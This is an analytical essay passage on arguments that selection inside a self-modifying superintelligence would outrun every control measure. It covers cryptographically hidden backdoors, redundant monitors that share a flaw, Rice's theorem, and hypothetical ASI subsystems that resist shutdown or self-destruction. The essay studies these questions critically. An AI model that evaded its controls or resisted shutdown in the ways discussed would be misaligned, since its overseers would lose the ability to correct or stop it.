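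Ellen's best evidence comes from work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Cryptographers have shown that someone who controls how a network is set up can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection will find, even with full access to the network. This rules out inspection as a complete defence. But planting such a backdoor took an adversary with a secret key and a careful design. Natural selection has neither, so we can infer little from the result about how often undetectable flaws would arise without an adversary.

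When Ellen raised these objections, Shulman replied that Ellen was overstating the role of error-correcting codes in his argument. He said the codes let the same programs survive for eons and keep evaluating later changes. They don't cover every change that learning could produce, but he thought there were other reasons why learned changes might preserve good or terrible properties. He didn't list them in the exchange.

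Ellen also thought that adaptable probes would outcompete probes with rigid code. Landry objected that a small directive couldn't steer such a large process. He compared it to one person trying to command 100,000 others shouting in an auditorium. The comparison fits computers poorly, because authority in a computer doesn't depend on size. A few lines in an operating system can stop a huge program from opening a file. Landry has a better point when he says that the directive would have to be far more detailed than Shulman supposed, since "producing welfare" is much harder to specify than access to a file.

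Anders Sandberg, whose conversation with Ellen was one of Petillo's sources, is more optimistic about reliability. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), a podcast episode, he recalled how people told the mathematician John von Neumann that a bigger computer would never work, because some of its valves would always be broken. Von Neumann replaced each logic gate with three gates and a majority vote. If each gate fails independently with probability *p*, and the voting part works, the group fails with probability

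3p² − 2p³.

If three parts each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority vote among them fails about 0.03% of the time. Grouping these groups in threes lowers the rate to about 3 in 10 million. If each part fails more than 50% of the time, voting raises the failure rate. The parts that do the voting also fail in practice, which lowers this threshold. Below the threshold, adding more levels of voting can make the whole as reliable as needed, even though its parts are unreliable.

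Sandberg thinks AI may have a similar threshold. He told the Future of Life Institute that nobody knows where it is, but that AI might cross it within a few years. He also distinguished reliability from predictability. A child can't predict what a good parent will do, but can rely on the parent to try to help. If AI can be reliable in this sense, Ellen's point that nobody can predict what learning machinery will do doesn't by itself show that the machinery is unsafe.

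Reliability that keeps improving would also matter for the claim that extinction becomes certain over infinite time. A constant risk of 1% per century adds up to certainty, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the total over all time stays below 2%. However, majority voting requires a clear standard of failure and independent failures. A logic gate has a right answer, but Ellen's argument is about cases where nobody can say in advance what the right answer is, and Sandberg's comparison does not resolve that problem.

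### A hundred layers of defence

In a comment on Petillo's post, Dakara proposed that an ASI could protect its values with 100 layers of defence, or 10,000 if necessary. When one layer malfunctioned, the others would detect and replace it, so selection would have to disable all of them at once. If each layer fails half the time and the failures are independent, all 100 fail together with probability 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about once in 10³⁰ trials.

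Now suppose the layers share a flaw, and something has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting it in each trial. That is about 10²⁴ times more likely than 100 independent failures. Adding 9,900 layers with the same flaw would not reduce the risk.

Layers can also fail one after another, and undetected failures can add up until no working layer is left. If one layer failed silently every five years, 100 layers would last 500 years. Dakara's scheme depends on the other layers detecting each failure, so it needs regular tests as much as it needs many layers.

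Machinery that keeps changing seems closer to the case where the layers share a flaw. Its layers would probably run on similar chips and learn from similar data, and standardisation lets mistakes spread quickly along with useful code. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because they all ran the same software. Ellen adds that redundancy works in aircraft because their code stays largely the same, while learning machinery would acquire functions that its safeguards were not built to handle.

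In response, Dakara proposed making the monitors different from one another and dividing the ASI into 100 parts, only one of which would learn anything new at a time. If that part suggested something terrible, the other 99 would still have their old values and would replace it. This deals with a flaw that enters through learning. But the 99 would have to judge plans that relied on knowledge they lacked, and once they all learned the same thing, they could all acquire the same flaw. The ASI would be safer if it learned more slowly, but also somewhat less capable.

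Landry used Boeing as an example of how several controls can fail together. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Workers had left out the bolts that held it, and nobody had caught the mistake, even though two earlier crashes had given Boeing good reason to tighten its procedures. Landry imagined that a text message had distracted a worker and a conversation that morning had upset an inspector. He thinks control fails wherever nobody thought to look, and that adding more supervisors doesn't help if they all overlook the same thing.

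The example shows that known checks can fail, since everyone at Boeing knew that the bolts mattered, but it doesn't show that errors build up without limit. Regulators grounded similar planes, and airlines inspected them and found loose bolts on some. Aviation has become very safe through many corrections of this kind. Landry replies that engineers normally face fewer unknowns as they learn more, whereas an ASI would keep creating new ones by learning. Investigators can also study an aviation failure afterwards, but nobody would be left to study a failure that killed everyone.

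### Rice's theorem

Landry's most mathematical argument uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For every non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can correctly decide for all programs whether they have it.

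The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program will ever output the word "fire". To find out whether a program *M* halts, we could write a new program that runs *M* silently and then outputs "fire". The new program outputs the word exactly when *M* halts, so the algorithm would reveal whether *M* halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. The same method works for any other non-trivial property.

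On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry compared an AI to a message from an alien civilisation, which nobody could know to be safe without reading it. He concluded that in the general case we can't tell whether a system will be "even 10% aligned over even 10 minutes". Rutt objected that engineers can't guarantee a bridge will never fall either, but can make the risk small enough. Landry answered that models of bridges give better and better approximations, but that there is no approximation at all for AI.

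Rutt then suggested sending a language model a million test inputs and studying the statistics. Landry agreed that this would work for a fixed range of inputs, but pointed out that a deployed system's outputs affect its later inputs. For example, people publish what a chatbot writes, and its successor trains on that text. The test results would then come from conditions that no longer held. This is a good objection to relying on tests alone, and it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

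The theorem doesn't support the claim about ten minutes. A computer can perform only a finite number of steps in that time, so running an isolated copy of the program would show how it responds to any given input. Landry warns that running a dangerous program means taking the risk, and nobody can try every input. These are practical problems of isolation and scale, and testing could still provide partial evidence.

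Rice's theorem also concerns a method that works for all programs, whereas engineers need only one program that they can show to be safe, and they can choose one for which a proof exists. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, which the team had designed with verification in mind. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the team never needed to verify arbitrary code. An AGI would be vastly larger, and nobody knows how to prove comparable results about the behaviour of a large neural network, but that difficulty is separate from undecidability.

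Landry replies that an AGI does count as the general case, because nobody can predict what it will learn. This would be true of a system that could replace its code with any program. But a system could instead accept only changes that came with a proof of safety. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though no algorithm can find a proof for every safe program. The checker could stay small and fixed while the rest of the system changed. It would reject many harmless improvements, so the system would adapt more slowly than a rival with looser checks.

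Such a checker would still need a formal definition of safety that covered effects on the physical world, and nobody has written one. Its hardware would also have to behave as the proof assumes. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware is correct, but self-sufficient machinery would redesign and manufacture its own hardware. Even if the proof were sound, selection could still act on physical effects that the formal model left out.

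## Whether an aligned AI could escape, and whether anything is proved

Even if the fifth step is true and no system can resist selection indefinitely, a superintelligence that cared about people could presumably work this out and act before it lost control. This is the objection commenters have raised most often. They have suggested that the AI could shut itself down, help for a limited time, keep itself simple or remain dependent on people.

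### Shutting down

In a comment on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a user called Prometheus imagined a werewolf biting a villager who cares about his neighbours. The shaman tells the villager that he will kill everyone in the village at the next full moon, and that no cure exists and no cage will hold him. Prometheus thought such a man would kill himself to save the village, and that a more capable man would also make sure no werewolf could ever bite anyone again.

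Landry replied that the story assumes what it is meant to prove, because a villager who "routinely works to protect" people is already aligned in a lasting way. Prometheus answered that the villager doesn't stay aligned, and that Petillo's post starts by granting that the ASI is aligned. Prometheus is right, because the plan only requires the AI's goals to last until it shuts down.

Landry then suggested that an ASI that found alignment impossible might drop the goal and pursue another, such as building better successors. But the ASI would only have found that it couldn't stay safe while running. It could still keep people alive by shutting itself down, so an ASI that wanted to keep them alive would have no reason to drop that goal. Landry also said that other goals might matter more to it, but then its designers would have failed at alignment in the ordinary sense.

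Ellen thought the two were using different meanings of "aligned". It could mean that an AI pursues the goals people gave it in the contexts it was built for, or that it cares for whatever people need in any context. Ellen thinks Landry accepts that engineers could build the first kind but considers the second physically intractable. Ellen acknowledged that the second kind, if possible, would contradict substrate-needs convergence. Shutting down in time seems to require much less than caring for everyone in every context.

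The stronger objection is that the AI might discover the danger too late. Ellen argues that by then selection among its components could have taken over its internal controls, and that even a built-in instruction to shut down might fail in a situation nobody had foreseen. Petillo thinks the outcome depends on how far deployment has gone. An ASI still inside a lab might only have to convince its operators that building it was a bad idea. One already running much of the world could make things worse by shutting down, because this would favour the parts that were hardest to shut down.

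Suppose an ASI runs on a billion machines and one in a million ignores the order to stop. The thousand machines left are all resistant. They will wear out within years if the mines and chip factories have stopped, but if the resistant parts include a whole supply chain, the shutdown has removed its competitors. This reply is therefore a good one to a plan for shutting down late, but it also implies that an aligned ASI could stop safely if it noticed the problem early. Preventing anyone else from building another ASI would be harder, and Petillo noted that this might require the large-scale deployment that makes shutdown risky.

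### Helping for 20 years

Dakara, who had proposed the hundred layers of defence, suggested that an ASI could spend 20 years giving humanity technology for its long-term survival and then destroy itself. Under Ellen's shorter 2023 post, another commenter had proposed that an ASI spend much less than 500 years documenting the dangers of AI and teaching people to reason better. Ellen replied that nobody should bet all life on Earth on the hope that an AI built under corporate competition would understand the argument and act on it. That is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it doesn't show that an aligned AI couldn't carry it out.

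Dakara's ASI would need to protect its values for only 20 years. It could use monitors that vote on repairs, so that half of them would have to malfunction together for the vote to fail, and separate systems that would shut it down if people came to harm. It could ask the best human hackers to attack copies of its defences, and run 10,000 simulations of the next 100,000 years.

Landry answered that simulations can't include unknown interactions, that some subsystems might want to preserve themselves, and that a second ASI might decline to destroy itself. Dakara thought the first ASI would prevent a second. He also thought it could merge its subsystems so that none could refuse, just as a man who jumps off a cliff takes his arms with him. Landry called this a fairy tale in which a white knight always saves the day.

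He is right about the simulations. If a model leaves out the effect that matters, running it 10,000 times won't correct the error. But in the same exchange he spoke of extinction over "something like the next few hundred years or so", and that timescale helps Dakara's argument. In the earlier illustration, a variant that spreads 1% better each month would grow only about 11-fold in 20 years, from one program in a million to about one in 90,000. With a 10% monthly advantage, it would reach half the population in 12 years, so 20 years wouldn't be safe at that rate, but the ASI could choose a shorter period.

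Dakara also asked about the alternative to building an ASI. If humanity would otherwise die out in 50 years, but would last a trillion years with an aligned ASI, people would have good reason to build it even if it killed everyone in the end. Landry maintained that building one makes things worse "for sure, eventually", and compared the ASI to a nuclear bomb going off in a city, which couldn't contain its own blast even if it wanted to. The comparison shows that power isn't the same as control, but not that the risk from an ASI over 20 years would be greater than the risks it could remove.

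### Staying simple, or staying dependent

Dakara also suggested that the ASI could stop using self-modifying machinery, delete or merge its subsystems, and stop making itself more intelligent. Petillo asked at what point it would stop being an ASI. Dakara didn't mind if it did, because a chatbot that could solve the hardest problems in physics and mathematics on request would be good enough. This seems right, since a system's safety doesn't depend on whether it counts as an ASI, and by asking the question Petillo concedes that there may be a safe course for a system that doesn't.

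Petillo's better argument was that people would build AGI to do things that are much harder without it, such as preventing ecological collapse, and that this sets a minimum for how capable and complex it has to be. Petillo added that a system that learns is changing, a system that changes is evolving, and a system that evolves can't be controlled. Dakara replied that this depends on a very strict meaning of control, under which people can't even control the position of a chair in their own room, because a burglar might move it. Petillo would trust an AI with a chair, but worried about inventions that change the state of the whole world. They ended up agreeing that whether selection is stronger than the ASI's defences is an open research question.

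Petillo also considered an AI that refused to automate certain tasks, so that it would always need people. Ellen has given a good reason to think this could work. A critic on LessWrong asked why failures would build up in an AGI, when failures in chip factories don't build up until everyone in the factory is dead. Ellen answered that a large part of the human economy keeps those factories going, so the factories can't do too much damage to the people they rely on, and that AGI would remove this constraint, leaving only its control mechanisms. An AI that still needed people would remain under the constraint.

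A real need for people would probably last longer than Dakara's automatic shutdown systems, because a variant could lose a shutdown switch through one small change but would need many changes to replace human workers throughout a supply chain. However, this need would only be a reason to keep the machinery's workforce alive, and that workforce might be a small part of humanity.

Petillo responds to all forms of self-restraint by arguing that someone else would build an unrestrained AI, which would make the safe one irrelevant. If the safe AI tried to stop them, it would need more power and would have to give up some of its restraint. Dakara thought an aligned ASI should stop them anyway. Competition is a serious problem, but Petillo had already accounted for it by listing the world's actual use of safe systems among the ordinary requirements for alignment. In the reply about rivals, Petillo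 argues only that people might not choose the safe design, which falls short of the nine-step argument's conclusion that an ASI would destroy life whatever its values.

### The missing proof

Landry and Ellen present their conclusion as derived. Landry told Dakara that the limits on prediction follow from logic and do not depend on how intelligent the system is. Petillo claims much less. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* distinguishes between plausible, likely and proven arguments, and aims only for plausibility. It leaves the proof of the fifth step out of scope.

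When a reader asked for a link to that proof, Ellen warned that the answer would be unsatisfying, and asked whether the reader would recognise a proof if a mathematician or philosopher wrote "a bunch of squiggles" on a whiteboard. Ellen said the reasoning used unfamiliar language and had to match how physical systems work as well as being logically valid. Ellen then listed what someone would have to examine, including how components change, which effects selection can act on and which effects control can correct. The list describes what a proof would have to cover, but Ellen didn't link to a proof.

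Elsewhere Ellen has denied claiming a mathematical proof, and says Landry reasoned in a formal notation of his own. After critics objected, they replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning". The critic who had asked about chip factories thought the burden was on Landry and Ellen to present their case in a clear and standard way, because otherwise anyone could write something impenetrable and tell every sceptic that they had misunderstood it.

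Mitchell Porter made a friendlier criticism under *The Control Problem*. He valued the argument for drawing attention to machines' lasting physical needs, but thought its claim of logical impossibility weakened it. He believed the argument showed, at best, that the problem was unsolvable in practice, and he would have used it to argue that building AI was unwise. Ellen compared this to colleagues wiping some of a mathematician's axioms off a blackboard, writing in their own, and then saying they understood the argument and found it valuable, but weakened by its claim of logical inevitability.

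Porter's judgement seems correct for now. An impossibility argument can rest on facts about the world. The argument against perpetual motion machines rests on the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested for well over a century, but nobody has tested the claim that selection must outpace every form of control.

The most serious attempt at a formal version came out of Landry's conversations with Anders Sandberg. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for collaborators, says that their fifth conversation arrived at a model based on hash functions. A hash function computes a checksum-like value from a file, and changing even one letter of the file scrambles the whole value. The question is how far an AGI's effects on the world resemble this. If small differences in its output had wildly different consequences, with safe and lethal results finely mixed together,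 a simpler control system couldn't tell them apart. The proposal says Sandberg described the model in terms of limits to finding tests that would keep the system's output as desired.

Suppose 99.9% of an AGI's possible actions are safe and the controller can't tell which. The chance that 1,000 independent actions are all safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 actions it is about 0.005%. But engineers mostly build machines so that similar actions have similar effects, which makes testing useful. A theorem about hash-like systems would matter only to the extent that AGI was hash-like. It would also cover only the limits of control, so the claim that selection pushes the machinery towards lethal conditions would still need a separate proof.

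After reading the research proposal, the critic expected it to lead to a sound paper, but one with assumptions too strong for anyone to learn much about AI from it. The critic compared the likely result to Rice's theorem and the good regulator theorem (roughly, that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls). Ellen thought both theorems were useful because they showed that control has some limits.

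The proposal planned one or more papers and said a mathematician from outside AI safety would independently start work on one. In June 2025 the organisers of a three-day workshop at the University of Louisville invited Sandberg, Landry and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable. The announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop*, listed formalising the topic among the workshop's aims. The reading list in *Limits to Control Workshop* by HΩ, the host organisation, included two "forthcoming" papers, one by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron on the limits of control and one by Richard Everheart on a logical framework.

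Neither paper seems to have appeared, and no full proof of the fifth step or of the convergence claim appears to be public as of December 2026. In July 2025 Ellen edited *Limits to Control*, a short description of the research field, which lists impossibility theorems among the things the field aims to "discover and verify". Landry posted longer versions of his 2025 replies to Dakara on his website. In the long extracts he shared on LessWrong, he argues in words, from Rice's theorem and analogies, and does not derive the rates at which selection and control would work.

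### How researchers have received it

Few people have engaged with the argument at length. Ellen named Sandberg and Linda Linsefors, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, as two who had the patience to do so, and Petillo as another who kept working through the premises. Even Sandberg, whom the research proposal describes as quick to pick up new fields, needed eight hours of conversation to understand the hash model.

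Landry's prose is one reason. Ellen at first disliked its ambiguity and confidence. On a three-hour call, some of Landry's answers made sense to Ellen, while others sounded like "a word salad". Ellen later wrote seven summaries, each of which needed a lot of one-to-one explanation. The critic tried a 134-page version of Landry's book *An Immanent Metaphysics* and could make no sense of it, then read about 50 pages of his articles and found them reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident. Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute who is usually sceptical of metaphysics, read the book and thought well enough of it to interview Landry in three parts.

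One LessWrong commenter also said Ellen kept making incomprehensible arguments and got "triggered" when people explained what was wrong with them. Ellen replied that people were passing judgement on a person before discussing the disagreement.

Ellen also complains that a well-known researcher did some light reading, found a claim that looked obviously false and dismissed the whole project, and that readers then downvoted Landry and Ellen's response. Ellen says that explaining the argument usually fails unless the other person puts in at least a fifth as much time as Ellen does. The critic replied that the researcher could hardly be expected to read a 517-page book on metaphysics first.

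Difficult writing doesn't make an argument false, and a quick reader can easily mistake this one for a claim about what AIs will plan to do. But researchers can't check the fifth step until someone writes it down in a form they can follow. Ellen compares the situation to Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematics can't have the complete foundations David Hilbert wanted. That result was also strange and unwelcome, yet John von Neumann saw its importance as soon as Gödel announced it in 1930, and anyone could check the proof when it was published the next year.

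### Campaigning against AGI

Landry, Ellen and Petillo conclude that people should stop trying to build AGI. Petillo doesn't need a proof to reach that conclusion. On a ten-point scale of how difficult alignment might be, Petillo places the dominant methods at 2 to 3 and thinks humanity won't survive a difficulty of 6 or more unless governance changes radically. Substrate-needs convergence would then be an argument about whether the difficulty is 9 or 10, and Petillo would want to stop either way. Dakara objected that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, already works on methods at about level 7.

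Ellen has since campaigned for this conclusion, including with Stop AI, a protest group that has blockaded AI company offices. Petillo criticised Ellen's post about the group for arguing at length for a 99% chance of extinction while leaving readers to work out why disruptive protest would help. Ellen agreed that the post needed a fuller theory of how protest would lead to change, but had no time to write one, and cited Just Stop Oil and the Children's March as cases where civil disobedience had worked. Ellen said the post was long because the explanation kept growing with every attempt to make it more rigorous.

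The critic didn't think an evolutionary argument could justify 99% confidence, because respected scientists often get such arguments wrong and people can change the incentives that selection acts on. A much lower probability would still be a strong reason to stop, but it wouldn't show that blockades are a good way to do it.

Ellen has also been sceptical of working with OpenAI or Anthropic, and has offered bets that the AI market will crash. Ellen would give any winnings to organisers working to restrict AI companies, and expects the companies to be easier to restrict once they have less money.
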